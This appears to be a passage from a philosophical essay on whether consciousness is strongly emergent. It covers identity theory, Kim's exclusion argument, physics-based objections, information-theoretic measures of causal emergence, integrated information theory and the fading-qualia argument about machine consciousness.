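The remaining dispute is whether strong emergence with fixed laws should have had the same starting probability as the identity theory. Someone who thinks that extra fundamental laws make a theory much less likely will give this form of strong emergence a lower starting probability, and a tight correlation will not change its probability relative to that of the identity theory.

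### Is the identity theory simpler?

Identity theorists think strong emergence should be considered much less plausible than their own view from the outset. Smart appealed to Occam's razor, the principle that we should not assume more kinds of thing than we need. The emergentist believes in the brain state, the experience and a law that connects them, while the identity theorist believes that the brain state and the experience are the same thing. Since both views predict the same correlations, identity theory seems to explain as much while assuming less.

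An identity also appears to remove the need for an explanation. Ned Block and Robert Stalnaker (1999), in *Conceptual Analysis, Dualism, and the Explanatory Gap*, imagine one group of historians studying Mark Twain and another studying Samuel Clemens. When the groups compare notes, they find that the two men were always in the same places at the same times. They could look for a law that kept the men together, but once they realise that Twain was Clemens, it makes no sense to ask why one went wherever the other did. Likewise, if pain is a certain brain state, it makes no sense to ask why the two always occur together.

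The emergentist can reply that Ockham's razor can decide only between theories that explain the same facts, and that Chalmers's answer to the comparison with water also applies here. The historians could have deduced that Twain was Clemens from everything the man did and wrote, but the identity theorist has to accept that a brain state is pain without deducing it.

In the example of the two neurons, the emergentist needs four facts about which state produces which experience, and the identity theorist needs four about which state is which experience. The identity theorist's advantage is that these identities add nothing to the world beyond the neurons. An emergentist who finds that hard to believe will say that the identity theorist avoids adding anything by leaving out the experience. This brings back the earlier disagreement about zombies and phenomenal concepts, which the tight correlation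 between neural states and experiences cannot settle.

Multiple realisation complicates the comparison. Suppose the creature sees red when either neuron is on by itself. Red cannot be identical with each of these states, because the states are not identical with each other. The identity theorist can say that red is the more general state of having exactly one neuron on. This reply works for real brains only if the neural states behind an experience have something in common. The colour studies suggest that they may in humans, but human pain and octopus pain are less likely to share a neural state that other experiences lack. If they don't share one, the identity theorist has to treat the two pains as different kinds of state or move towards functionalism.

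Multiple realisation makes a simple theory harder to find on both sides, and the emergentist is not much better off. A law that covered both humans and octopuses would need the same common feature. Without one, the emergentist would need separate fundamental laws for different kinds of brain.

Parsimony is still an advantage of the identity theory. Someone who finds the arguments about deducibility inconclusive can reasonably prefer the view that adds no new properties or laws. The identity theory would be false if experience and brain activity varied independently, so their close covariation keeps it viable, but covariation alone would not justify preferring it.

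Kripke's argument about rigid designators, which he gave in lectures in 1970 and published as *Naming and Necessity*, counts against the identity theory. A rigid designator refers to the same thing in every possible world where that thing exists. "Benjamin Franklin" is rigid, but "the inventor of bifocals" is not, because someone else could have invented them. If two rigid designators refer to the same thing, they do so in every possible world where it exists. Kripke takes "pain" and the name of a brain state to be rigid, so if pain is that brain state, neither could exist without the other. Yet this seems possible. He explains a similar appearance with heat and molecular motion by saying that we are imagining the sensation of heat without the motion. He argues that no such explanation works for pain, because the sensation of pain is pain. His argument does not depend on how closely experience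 and the brain vary together in our world. Physicalists who explain the conceivability of zombies through phenomenal concepts can explain the apparent separability of pain and brain state in the same way.

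## Whether a strongly emergent experience could affect neurons

A woman holds her hand in iced water until it hurts too much, then takes it out. (A hot pan would be a poor example, because the reflex that pulls the hand back runs through the spinal cord and starts before the person feels pain.) If her pain is strongly emergent, a fundamental law connects it with the state of her brain. That law leaves open whether the pain also helps cause her hand to move. The more tightly the law ties the pain to her brain state, the harder it is to identify any effect that the pain itself has.

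### Causal closure

Gabbani (2013) collects several versions of causal closure, the thesis that every physical event that has a cause has a sufficient physical cause. Kim's strict version says that we never leave the physical domain, however far we trace the causes and effects of a physical event. Barbara Montero's version is close to the definition above and allows a non-physical cause to act alongside the physical one. David Papineau's version says that prior physical events determine every physical event, or at least its chances, "according to physical laws". Including chances covers events like the decay of a radium atom, which may have no sufficient cause.

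The two versions also differ because only Papineau's mentions physical laws. Suppose one law gives the woman pain whenever her brain is in state P, and another lets the pain act on her motor neurons. Given both laws, P is sufficient for the movement, so Montero's version can be true even though the pain helps cause the movement. Papineau's version is false, because P would not lead to the movement under the laws of physics alone. An emergentist who wants pain to have new powers therefore has to deny Papineau's version.

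Physics has not always implied closure. The encyclopedia article *Causal Closure of the Physical Domain* contrasts Leibniz with Newton. Leibniz held that bodies change velocity only when other bodies strike them. This left no room for the mind to move the body, and he concluded that it never does. Newton allowed forces that act without contact, such as gravity, and his system could accommodate more of them, so closure depended on which forces exist. Physiologists of the nineteenth and twentieth centuries studied living bodies in detail and found only the familiar forces.

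### Kim's exclusion argument

Kim (2006), in *Emergence*, argues that emergent properties have trouble doing any causal work of their own. Let P be the woman's neural state just before she moves, M her pain, and P* the activity in her motor cortex that lifts the hand a moment later. The argument then runs:

1. M emerges from P, so by law P is sufficient for M.
2. Suppose that M causes P*, so that by law M is sufficient for P*.
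3. Then P is sufficient for P*, and so counts as a cause of it.
4. P does not cause P* by first causing M, because emergence is not a causal process.
5. Therefore M is either unnecessary as a cause of P* or a second cause of something that P already causes.

Step 1 relies on fixed dependence. If P produced pain only 90% of the time, it would not be sufficient for M, and step 3 would not follow. The pain could then affect something the neurons had not already determined. But under Papineau's version of closure, the pain would still have no effect, because physical events would already fix the chance that the hand rises.

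An experience that could not affect neurons could not affect later experiences either. If the pain makes the woman anxious, her anxiety has its own neural base, and Kim argues that the pain can cause the anxiety only by causing that base. He points out that we relieve pain in the same way, by taking ibuprofen to get rid of the neural state that produces it.

The argument depends on step 4 more than it may seem to. The first domino in a row is sufficient to topple the last, given the dominoes in between, but those dominoes still help topple it. O'Connor and Wong can use this comparison because they think the brain state precedes and causes the pain. But by the time the pain begins, the brain is in a new state, P′. If P′ leads to P* by the laws of physics alone, the pain is again unnecessary. Their model avoids step 4, but it gives pain an effect of its own only if closure is false.

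### Two causes, or no effects

An emergentist could accept that the movement has two sufficient causes, like a death by firing squad in which each bullet would have been fatal on its own. *Exclusion Problem* considers it implausible that this happens whenever a mental state has a physical effect. A fixed law makes the coincidence less strange, since it guarantees that the pain occurs whenever its base does. But the pain would contribute nothing that the neurons had not already supplied. Kim says this goes against the spirit of emergentism, and the pain would also fail Wilson's test, which requires a power that the base lacks.

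Epiphenomenalists accept that experience has no effects, so their view is consistent with complete causal closure. Samuel Alexander mocked it for supposing that nature contains something that has nothing to do and is "kept for show". The more serious problem is that, on this view, the woman's pain plays no part in making her say "that hurts", or in making philosophers write about pain.

The physicist Sean Carroll argues that this view undermines itself. A zombie would report an inner life as sincerely as we do, and would say that it had checked by introspection. If our reports have the same physical causes as the zombie's, he thinks we should conclude that introspection about experience is unreliable, yet introspection was the reason for believing in non-physical experience. Chalmers answers that we know our experiences by being directly acquainted with them, not by noticing their effects.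 The epiphenomenalist can add that a falling barometer is good evidence of a storm even though the storm doesn't cause it to fall, because low pressure causes both. In the same way, one neural state could produce both the pain and the report of it. If a law linked that neural state to pain, the report would be reliable, but this would not give someone who doubted the law a reason to believe in it.

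Some psychologists claim experimental support for epiphenomenalism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mental Causation* describes how Daniel Wegner drew on work by Benjamin Libet, who recorded brain activity that began before people were aware of deciding to move. Wegner concluded that unconscious processes, rather than conscious intentions, cause our actions. But an intention with earlier causes may still have effects, like a domino in the middle of a row, and some dualists cite the same experiments to support their own accounts of how the mind affects the body.

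### Carroll's argument from physics

The remaining option is to deny closure and accept that neurons sometimes behave in ways we would not expect from known physical laws. Papineau has argued against this from the conservation of energy and momentum. Gibb replies that Papineau's argument relies on two assumptions that a dualist can reject. One is that nothing can redistribute energy or momentum without supplying some. The other is that a non-physical thing could affect a physical system only by changing the amount of energy or momentum in it or by redistributing them. Conservation laws restrict how pain could affect neurons, but they do not show by themselves that it could not.

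Carroll (2021), in *Consciousness and the Laws of Physics*, appeals to a more detailed body of physics, the Core Theory, which combines the Standard Model of particle physics with Einstein's theory of gravity for weak fields. The theory describes how the electrons, protons and neutrons that make up brains behave. Given the complete state of a brain, it predicts how that state will evolve, apart from the random outcomes of quantum measurements. It does not cover dark matter or the Big Bang, but according to *Physics in 100 Years* (2015), experimenters have tested its equations more accurately, and under more extreme conditions, than biology requires.

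The theory applies where gravity is weak and particles do not exchange too much energy. Experiments have confirmed it up to about 10¹¹ electronvolts, while chemical reactions in the body involve less than 10². For the theory to fail in a brain because of the energies involved, physicists would have to be wrong about its range by a factor of more than a billion. Carroll argues that the brain's roughly 10²⁷ particles do not change this, because they are very thinly spread by the standards of particle physics. The theory is also local, meaning that a field at one point responds only to the fields at that same point, so an electron behaves the same way in a brain as in a rock.

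Carroll describes what someone who rejected this would have to change. Pain might alter the masses and charges of particles, so that an electron's mass m became m(S), where S is a situation that includes the experience. It might instead alter the chances of quantum outcomes. The ordinary rule, called the Born rule, gives the probability of an outcome a as

p(a) = |ψₐ|²

where ψₐ is a number that the quantum state assigns to that outcome. The revised rule would be p(a) = f(ψₐ, Mₐ), with Mₐ standing for some mental factor. Neither change is incoherent, but a change in a particle's mass would seem to violate the conservation of energy, unless the energy moved to or from some "mental sector" that nobody has described.

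Broad would have rejected the inference from particle colliders to brains, because colliders show only how the parts behave in other combinations. Carroll concedes that existing data do not exclude laws that take effect only in complex arrangements of particles. But anyone who proposes such a law has to give up locality, a basic principle of a very successful theory, and nothing in physics itself suggests that the theory fails in brains. This is a strong reason to doubt that experience has new powers, but it does not count against the existence of experience without them.

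Simpson (2024), in *Cosmopsychism and the Laws of Physics*, replies that reality could have mental aspects without changing the known laws. On his account, the cosmos as a whole has mental properties, which explain why nature is lawful at all. This may avoid a conflict with physics, but it does not give the woman's pain any effect on her neurons beyond what the known laws predict.

### A consistent form of strong emergence

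Carroll and Parola (2024) later worked out what strong emergence would require. *What Emergence Can Possibly Mean* classifies kinds of emergence by how the states in a lower-level theory relate to those in a higher-level one. In the ordinary cases, we get very nearly the same answer whether we switch to the higher-level description before or after calculating how the system changes. For example, we can work out the Earth's centre of mass today and calculate its orbit for a year, or follow every particle for a year and then work out the centre of mass.

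| Type | Relation between the levels | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Many lower-level states correspond to one higher-level state, and the lower level need not have separate parts | Classical mechanics arising from quantum mechanics |
| 1 | Each higher-level thing consists of a local group of lower-level parts | The Earth's centre of mass; gliders in the Game of Life |
| 2 | Higher-level things or their interactions are not local, but the lower-level state still determines them | A treaty between countries |
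| 3 | The higher level has additional variables that the lower-level state does not determine | Strongly emergent consciousness |

Carroll and Parola count types 0 to 2 as weak emergence. For type 3, they propose that a part aᵢ, such as an electron, changes according to a rule with three terms, which in simplified notation is:

aᵢ(t + Δt) = Sᵢ(aᵢ) + Iᵢ(aᵢ, neighbours) + σᵢ(a) × Nᵢ(aᵢ, others, b)

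S is what the electron would do by itself, and I is the ordinary influence of other particles. N is a new influence that depends on an additional variable b, such as the intensity of a pain. The "filter" σ depends on the state of the whole system, a. It is zero in a collider, where only a few particles interact, and nonzero in special arrangements such as a working brain. Physicists could therefore have tested the first two terms very accurately without encountering the third. Carroll and Parola see no reason in physics to believe in such a term, and many reasons to doubt it.

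Because b is independent of the particles, two brains in exactly the same physical state could differ in b, so the woman could be in more pain than her physical duplicate. Carroll and Parola mention Chalmers's theory as an example of strong emergence, but his psychophysical laws do not allow such a difference, because they would make b a function of the physical state, b = g(a). If we substitute g(a) for b, the third term depends only on the particles, and the rule has the form that Carroll and Parola give for type 2. They call this "counterfeit" downward causation because the higher level seems to act on the particles, although the particles' own state determines everything they do.

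The rigidity objection therefore succeeds against this definition, because an experience fixed by the brain state is not a type 3 variable. It is weaker against Chalmers's definition, because the classification concerns how states change, and a reasoner could not deduce what anything feels like from a rule for the motion of particles. An emergentist could also insist that the third term holds because of the pain, even though an equation without the pain would describe the same motion.

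### What an experiment would have to find

A third term would make neurons behave differently from what known physics predicts. An experimenter could look for this difference in an ion channel, a protein in the cell membrane that opens and closes to control the flow of charged atoms. The experimenter would compare the same kind of channel while a person was in pain and while they were not, with the voltage, temperature and chemistry around the channel matched. Since the Core Theory is local, the channel should open equally often in both conditions, whatever is happening elsewhere in the brain.

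A small effect would be hard to detect. Suppose a channel is normally open 50% of the time and pain raises this to 50.1%. To detect the difference at five standard errors, the usual requirement for a discovery in particle physics, an experimenter would need about 12.5 million independent observations in each condition. They would also have to rule out every ordinary influence that differed between the conditions, such as a hormone or a nearby electric field.

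Physiologists have not needed a new force to explain what neurons do, but this is weaker evidence against such a force than it seems. Much of what they know about ion channels comes from isolated nerve fibres, slices of brain tissue and cells grown in a dish, where a force that acts only in a whole conscious brain would be absent.

Under a fixed law, pain always comes with a particular organisation of the brain, so even a positive result would not show which of the two was responsible. Evidence for a type 3 variable would require identical brain states that developed differently in a way quantum chance did not explain, but a brain is never in exactly the same state twice.

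### From Sperry's wheel to Ellis's ion channels

Some defenders of downward causation think that experience can affect neurons without any new forces. One was the neuroscientist Roger Sperry, whom Kim (1999) quotes in *Making Sense of Emergence*. Sperry compared nerve impulses to the molecules of a wheel rolling downhill, which go where the wheel takes them "whether they like it or not". He thought that conscious properties similarly control the flow of impulses in the brain, though they also depend on those impulses.

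Kim distinguishes between a whole affecting its parts at the same moment and affecting them later. If the woman's pain at noon depends on a certain neuron firing then, the pain can't also cause that firing, since the neuron must already be firing for the pain to exist. The pain at noon could affect the neuron a moment later without this circularity. Kim agrees that this kind of downward causation is common. For example, when he walks to the kitchen, his organs go with him. But if the whole's property is emergent, the exclusion argument applies again, because the neurons the pain depends on at noon could account for what happens next.

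Sperry's wheel is weakly emergent, so it doesn't show how a strongly emergent experience could affect neurons. As the wheel rolls downhill, a molecule on its rim moves in a series of arches that it would never follow alone, but someone who knew the slope and the forces between neighbouring molecules could deduce the whole path. The molecules hold each other in place, so the wheel's organisation constrains how each one moves. Lloyd Morgan, one of the British emergentists, had claimed that physical events in a living thing run a different course because life is present. Few would disagree if he meant that matter behaves differently when it is organised as a living thing, but if he meant that the organisation and the known forces together could not account for the difference, he was denying that physics is causally closed.

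The cosmologist George Ellis gives examples closer to the brain. A sodium ion can enter a neuron only if a channel is open, which depends on the voltage across the membrane and therefore on signals from many other cells. Ellis argues that higher-level conditions like these determine which of the many physically possible events take place, and that the laws of physics alone do not. He makes a similar argument about computer programs and transistors.

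He is right that the laws alone are not enough, because predictions also require knowing the state of the system. But the reasoner in Chalmers's thought experiment knows both. The voltage depends on where the charged particles are, so a complete description of the particles already includes it. Carroll accepts that context matters in this way in biology. Bacteria, for example, switch genes on and off according to how crowded they are. They can do this because they have internal machinery for detecting their surroundings.

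Ellis also appeals to quantum chance, which prevents the present physical state from fixing a single future. But if the Born rule holds, the physical state still fixes the probabilities, and a pain that changed them would break the rule. His examples are good evidence that explanations in biology need to mention organisation, but they do not show that an experience has powers its base lacks.

### Separating causation from physical determination

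A recent proposal accepts that physics determines everything a brain does and denies that this leaves the mind without causal power. Ohmura and Kuniyoshi, in the 2026 revision of their 2025 paper *Avoiding Epiphenomenalism in Theories of Consciousness*, point out that an equation of physics relates quantities without saying which is the cause. Force equals mass times acceleration, and acceleration equals force divided by mass. But we can change an object's acceleration by pushing it, and we can't change the push by altering the acceleration. They follow the computer scientist Judea Pearl in writing such one-way relations with a special sign:

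a := f/m

On this view, causation concerns what would happen if someone intervened, and the equations of physics do not contain that information. Ohmura and Kuniyoshi conclude that physics requires only determinism and that causal closure is an additional assumption.

With their "Dual-Laws Model", Ohmura and Kuniyoshi try to describe a brain in which the whole acts on its parts. They treat networks of neurons as mathematical functions. At the higher level, the brain selects several of these functions and combines them into an equation, such as one requiring two functions to give the same result whichever is applied first. Feedback then adjusts the neurons and synapses in the selected networks until the equation holds. Changing the selection changes what the neurons do, so they call the selection a cause. They think consciousness requires this kind of feedback and stops when the feedback stops.

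The model makes clear what it could mean for higher-level organisation to control neurons. But Ohmura and Kuniyoshi say that it introduces no non-physical forces, and that replacing := with an ordinary equals sign turns it into a deterministic physical model. Physical states in the brain also represent the selection. A reasoner with all the physical facts could therefore predict everything in the model, and it does not supply the new powers that Wilson's definition requires. Ohmura and Kuniyoshi take no position on felt qualities in themselves, so their account of control would be the same whether or not pain could be deduced from physics.

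Fixed dependence is a problem even within this framework. Ohmura and Kuniyoshi deny that a higher-level property can directly cause the neural states that determine it, because nobody could change the property without changing those states. They therefore treat the selection as the cause and give consciousness only an indirect effect, by influencing what the brain selects next.

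## What mathematical measures of emergence can show

A flock of starlings can turn and stretch as if it were a single animal, so it can seem to behave independently of the individual birds. Several groups of researchers have proposed ways to measure this kind of independence in data, including brain recordings. If brain activity in conscious people scored highly on such a measure, that might look like evidence that consciousness is strongly emergent.

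The measures rely on mutual information, written I(X; Y), which is how much learning X reduces uncertainty about Y. It is 0 bits if X and Y are unrelated, and 1 bit if Y is the result of a fair coin flip and X reveals that result.

### Effective information

Erik Hoel, Larissa Albantakis and Giulio Tononi argued in 2013 that a higher-level description of a system can have more causal power than the lower-level description it summarises. Their measure is effective information, which is how much information the system's state would carry about its next state if an experimenter set the first state at random, with every state equally likely (Barnett and Seth, 2021, *Dynamical independence*). Hoel and his colleagues call a higher-level description causally emergent if it has more effective information than the lower-level one.

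A system of two bits, each either 0 or 1, shows how this can happen. Suppose that if both bits are 1, they stay that way, and that any of the other three states (00, 01 and 10) is followed by one of those three at random. If the experimenter sets the system to each of the four states equally often, the effective information is about 0.81 bits. Now suppose we record only whether both bits are 1. The answer never changes from one step to the next, so if the experimenter sets it to yes half the time and no half the time, the effective information is 1 bit. The simpler description has more effective information because it leaves out the random movement among the three states.

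But the experimenter has also changed the odds. "Both bits are 1" describes one of the four states, so it came up a quarter of the time in the first experiment and half the time in the second. With the original odds, the higher-level description would also carry 0.81 bits. Rosas, Mediano and colleagues (2020) point out in *Reconciling emergences* that if we use the same odds at both levels, the higher level can never carry more information than the lower one. They also object that giving every state equal odds may give weight to changes that the real system never undergoes. Barnett and Seth add that many systems with continuous states have no uniform distribution.

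The gain comes from comparing two different experiments, so it does not show that the higher level adds anything to what the bits do. Someone who thinks causation concerns what would happen under intervention may still reasonably want to consider unusual states.

### Parity

Rosas and colleagues compare a feature of the whole system with its parts taken one at a time. If V is the feature and Xⱼ is the state of part j, the simplest version of their criterion is:

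Ψ = I(V now; V next) − Σⱼ I(Xⱼ now; V next)

The first term measures how well the feature V predicts its own future, and the sum totals how well each part alone predicts that future. If Ψ is above zero, V is causally emergent in their sense, meaning it carries information about the system's future that no single part carries.

One of their examples is parity, which is even if the number of 1s is even and odd otherwise. Suppose that two bits start at random, and that at each step a coin toss determines whether both flip or neither does. Then 00 can become 11 and 01 can become 10, but the parity never changes. The present parity therefore predicts the next parity with 1 bit of information. Someone who knows only one of the bits has no idea whether the parity is even or odd, so each bit alone predicts it with 0 bits:

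Ψ = 1 − (0 + 0) = 1

Rosas and colleagues let the parity change occasionally. If it stays the same in 90% of the steps, Ψ falls to about 0.53. They compare this kind of feature to a statistical ghost because it persists without any single bit influencing it.

Someone who can see both bits can tell what the parity is, and if they also know the rule about the coin, they can deduce that the parity will never change. The bits completely fix the parity at every moment, yet it has dynamics of its own in the sense that we can predict it without knowing either bit. Mediano, Rosas and colleagues (2022) explain in *Greater than the parts* that these two facts are compatible, because supervenience relates the whole to its parts at an instant, while their kind of emergence concerns prediction over time.

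So even if the brain fixes experience at each moment, it doesn't follow that experience has no dynamics of its own. But such dynamics wouldn't be evidence of strong emergence. The parity of two bits has them, yet it is fully deducible from the bits and has no new powers, since the two bits together predict everything the parity predicts.

The same is true of more complicated examples. Rosas and colleagues applied the criterion to the Game of Life on a 15-by-15 grid. They set pairs of moving patterns on a collision course, ran the rules for 1,000 steps and asked whether the types of pattern at the start predicted the types at the end. Ψ was about 0.58, although patterns like these are Chalmers's standard example of what an ideal reasoner could deduce.

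They also found a positive Ψ in recordings from 64 electrodes on the brain of a macaque that was reaching for things. The feature was a computer program's estimate of the monkey's wrist position. The program calculated this estimate from the recordings, so the feature was deducible from them by design.

The value of Ψ also depends on what we count as a part. We could describe the two bits by the first bit and the parity, instead of the first bit and the second. Both descriptions contain the same information, because each can be worked out from the other. But parity is now one of the parts, and its present value predicts its future value, so Ψ = 1 − (0 + 1) = 0. Mediano and colleagues think a theory about wholes and parts should depend on the choice of parts in this way. But this dependence means Ψ cannot measure strong emergence as Chalmers defines it, because his ideal reasoner knows all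 the physical facts about a brain, however we divide it up. Rosas and colleagues say that their theory concerns prediction and is unrelated to his view.

A Ψ of zero or less does not rule out causal emergence, because the sum counts information more than once if several parts share it. Suppose we add three more bits that are copies of each other and never change, and let V combine the parity of the first two bits with the value of the copies. V's current value gives 2 bits of information about its future value, and each copy gives 1 bit, so Ψ = 2 − 3 = −1. The parity is just as emergent as before, but the criterion misses it. Researchers are still refining these estimates, as in *Improved estimators of causal emergence for large systems* (2026).

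### Dynamical independence

Barnett and Seth compare a higher-level process with the complete lower-level state, not with one part at a time. They call a process Y dynamically independent of a lower-level process X if, once we know Y's past, learning X's past would not help us predict what Y does next. If H is the uncertainty that remains, measured in bits, the condition is that the following quantity, called transfer entropy, is zero:

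T = H(Y next | Y past) − H(Y next | Y past, X past)

Their example is a galaxy. The average position of its stars and their total momentum are enough to predict how both will change, without any information about individual stars. Most other summaries would fail the test. For example, to predict how many stars will be in the left half of the galaxy next year, we would need to know which stars are near the middle and where they are heading.

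Barnett and Seth consider only higher-level processes that add nothing to what can be predicted from the lower level. They call these processes "ontologically reducible" and do not present them as strongly emergent. They write that such a process seems to have a life of its own only to "a beholder blind to the micro-level dynamics".

Dynamical independence does not require the higher level to be predictable. If we replace both bits with new coin tosses at every step, neither their past parity nor the past bits themselves help predict their next parity, so T is zero. *Software in the natural world* (2024) notes that noise can be dynamically independent without any underlying causal structure. Barnett and Seth see this as an advantage, because researchers who find pure noise in a system can separate it from the rest.

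The three measures give different verdicts on the two-bit systems:

| Rule | Feature | Gain in effective information | Ψ | T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 stays; the other states change at random among themselves | Whether both bits are 1 | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0 |
| Both bits flip or neither does | Parity | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| New coin tosses replace both bits | Parity | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Only the feature in the top row is emergent according to Hoel's measure. The criterion of Rosas and colleagues also counts the conserved parity as emergent, and all three features are dynamically independent. Yet in every row, someone who knew the bits and the rule could deduce everything about the feature, including how likely it is to change. The measures differ over which deducible patterns are interesting enough to call emergent.

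### Patients with disorders of consciousness

When researchers scan a whole brain, the feature to test is rarely obvious. Rosas and colleagues proved that a system has a causally emergent feature only if its parts carry synergistic information about its future, which is information they provide together but not separately. Mediano and colleagues compare this to vision. We can see an object's colour with either eye, but we need both for stereoscopic depth. Researchers can estimate a brain's "emergence capacity" by measuring synergy, without choosing a feature first.

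*Reduced emergent character of neural dynamics in patients with a disrupted connectome* (Luppi, Mediano and colleagues, 2023) compared emergence capacity in functional MRI scans of 18 healthy people and 21 patients with chronic disorders of consciousness after severe brain injuries. Ten patients were in a vegetative state, and 11 were minimally conscious, meaning they occasionally showed signs of responding. To measure emergence capacity, the researchers estimated how much synergistic information each pair of brain regions' activity carried about its own activity two seconds later, then averaged the results across pairs. Emergence capacity was significantly lower in both groups of patients than in the healthy people. It also tended to be lower in the vegetative patients than in the minimally conscious ones, but this difference was not significant (p = 0.072).

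The comparison between the two groups of patients is more informative about consciousness, because both groups had serious brain damage. A larger study might find a clear difference. Averaging over pairs also misses anything that only larger groups of regions do together. For example, if three bits conserved their parity and otherwise changed at random, no pair of them would show any synergy. Because the researchers recorded the brains without intervening, their results are about prediction. Blood flow or some other unmeasured factor could cause part of the pattern.

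Luppi and colleagues also built computer models of the brain using the average wiring of each group, and ran each model 40 times. Emergence capacity was highest with the healthy wiring and lowest with the wiring of the vegetative patients, and this time all the differences between groups were significant. Damaged connections may therefore be enough to explain the patients' lower scores. The models use equations for the activity of connected groups of neurons, with no psychophysical laws. If they can reproduce the differences in emergence capacity, those differences are not evidence that such laws exist. Emergence capacity may still be a useful marker of consciousness.

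### Integrated information theory

Tononi's integrated information theory (IIT) goes further than these measures by identifying experience with a kind of structure. Its supporters take it as certain that any experience exists for the person who has it and is structured, specific, unified and definite. From each of these "axioms" they derive a requirement for the physical system involved. Unity, for example, requires the whole system to have causal power that it would lose if it were divided into separate parts. The theory measures this with a quantity called Φ (phi).

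Suppose two switches each copy the other's last position. If we cut the connection between them, neither has anything to copy, so the pair loses causal power. If each switch instead keeps its own position, separating them changes nothing, and Φ is zero. A brain has a vast number of possible groups of neurons, and to apply IIT we would have to work out how the state of each group constrains what could have come before and what could come next. Together, these constraints make up the system's cause-effect structure. According to IIT, every property of an experience corresponds to a property of this structure.

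The identity differs from the one Smart proposed when he said that sensations are brain processes. Signorelli, Cea and Prentner (2026) point out in *We need to explain subjective experience* that IIT's supporters treat experience as what fundamentally exists, define the physical in terms of what a conscious observer can observe and manipulate, and reject the idea that consciousness emerges from matter. IIT is therefore a rival to strong emergence, even though its supporters have helped develop the mathematics of causal emergence.

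Signorelli and colleagues have two main objections to the way the theory connects experience with structure. First, its supporters call the axioms immediate and irrefutable but find them through introspection and reasoning, without a systematic method for describing experience. If the axioms misdescribe experience, the requirements derived from them may pick out the wrong physical structure. Second, the theory seems to explain in both directions, because it makes experience more fundamental than anything physical but is also meant to explain experience by the objective properties of the brain.

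Sanfey (2023) argues in *Simultaneity of consciousness with physical reality* that any theory identifying experience with a physical structure must lead to panpsychism. This is too strong as a general claim, since an identity theorist could choose a structure found only in brains. The objection is stronger against IIT, because very simple systems can have a Φ above zero, but panpsychists would not regard that as a problem.

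Sanfey also argues that a large structure cannot have more causal power than its microscopic parts unless there is some new law. Whether this is right depends on whether the parts are taken separately or together. Parity predicts more than the bits do separately without any new law, because the bits together predict just as much. If IIT's supporters mean that the whole does more than all its parts do together, they do need a new law.

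Even if Φ were high whenever people were conscious and low whenever they were not, IIT's claim that an experience is identical to a cause-effect structure would need a separate argument. A strong emergentist could accept all of IIT's calculations and read this claim as a psychophysical law, with the cause-effect structure as input and the experience as output. The emergentist could then at least specify which systems are conscious and what determines the character of their experiences, which Woodward found hard to do.

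## What follows for machine consciousness

For a strong emergentist, a machine is conscious if a fundamental law links its states to experience, but the definition of strong emergence leaves open whether any law does. Under the fixed law, the creature with a two-neuron brain sees blue when only neuron B is on. If engineers built a copy with two silicon switches instead of neurons, the copy would see blue when only switch B was on if the law applied to anything with the same pattern of parts on and off, but it would see nothing if the law applied only to neurons. Either version of the law would hold without exception, nobody could deduce either from physics, and both would predict the same experiences for every creature that has neurons.

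*In Search of a Biological Crux for AI Consciousness* (Saad 2024) follows Chalmers in separating the question of what consciousness is from that of which systems have it. Saad thinks that failing to separate them is a persistent source of confusion about AI. Emergentists therefore need a further argument about what the psychophysical laws tie consciousness to, which might be a system's organisation, its biological material or a physical field it produces.

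### Organisation

Chalmers thinks the laws are framed in terms of organisation. In *The Conscious Mind* (1996) he defended a principle of organisational invariance, which Mogensen (2024) examines in *How to Resist the Fading Qualia Argument*. Two systems have the same functional organisation if their parts correspond and the same pattern of cause and effect links those parts to each other and to the system's inputs and outputs. The organisation must be described in enough detail to determine everything the systems can do. According to the principle, if a system is conscious, any other system with the same organisation and in the same state has exactly the same experience, whatever it is made of.

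The principle holds only under our laws of nature, so Chalmers can still say that zombies are possible in worlds with other laws. He is in effect a functionalist about which systems are conscious, but he does not think consciousness is itself a functional property.

His main argument for the principle is known as the fading-qualia argument ("qualia" are the felt qualities of experience). Dave is watching a loud, colourful basketball game. Robot has the same organisation as Dave, but with silicon chips for neurons. Suppose that Robot has no experience. The argument then runs:

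1. Imagine a series of systems between Dave and Robot, each with one more neuron replaced by a chip that does the same job.
2. Experience is present at the start of the series and absent at the end, so it either stops suddenly or fades.
3. If it stops suddenly, replacing a single neuron removes a rich experience completely. Chalmers thinks this would be a break unlike any other in the laws of nature, and that its position would be arbitrary.
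4. If it fades, someone halfway along, called Joe, sees a pale pink where Dave sees bright red. But Joe has Dave's organisation, so he says and believes that the colours are bright.
5. It is implausible that a rational person with nothing functionally wrong could be so mistaken about his own experience.
6. Therefore Robot is probably conscious after all.

Ned Block disputes the fifth step. He says something is wrong with Joe, whose introspection is misfiring, and that Chalmers assumes the point at issue if he calls Joe healthy just because Joe's organisation matches Dave's. Mistakes on this scale do happen. Some people with Anton syndrome, who are blind from brain damage, insist that they can see. Chalmers can answer that their brains do not function normally, but this answer works only if normal function is enough for accurate introspection, which Block denies.

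### Vague boundaries

Mogensen suggests an alternative to sudden loss and fading. Suppose that an experience is essentially a pattern of activity in brain tissue, as water is essentially H2O. As chips replace neurons, it becomes unclear whether the system still has brain activity, because "brain" has no sharp boundary. Mogensen suggests that there is then no definite answer to whether Joe is having Dave's vivid experience or no experience at all, which is different from Joe having a faded experience.

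Suppose that reasonable definitions of "brain activity" require anywhere from 40% to 60% of the active material to be neural. With 70% neural material, Joe definitely sees the game, and with 30% he definitely does not. With 50%, he sees it according to half of the definitions, and some philosophers would say that "Joe sees the game" is true to degree 0.5. No single replacement definitely ends the experience, and Joe never definitely has an experience that differs from the one he reports.

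Many philosophers, including Chalmers, doubt that there can be borderline cases of consciousness. Mogensen replies that a sharp line between unconscious and conscious ancestors is hard to believe, because animals evolved in small steps. Schwitzgebel (2026), in *AI and Consciousness*, lists sharp boundaries among ten features that may be essential to consciousness, and argues that neither introspection nor conceptual analysis can show which of them are essential. If he is right, Mogensen's opponents cannot simply rule out borderline cases.

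Some philosophers think that even vague words have sharp boundaries, though nobody can know where they are. On their view, a single replacement would end Joe's experience. Mogensen argues that this would be less strange than it sounds. If someone writes "Kim is wearing bright yellow socks" in fainter and fainter pencil, the socks described remain bright yellow until the sentence can no longer be read. Similarly, the neural activity that carries Joe's experience could degrade while the colours he sees stay bright.

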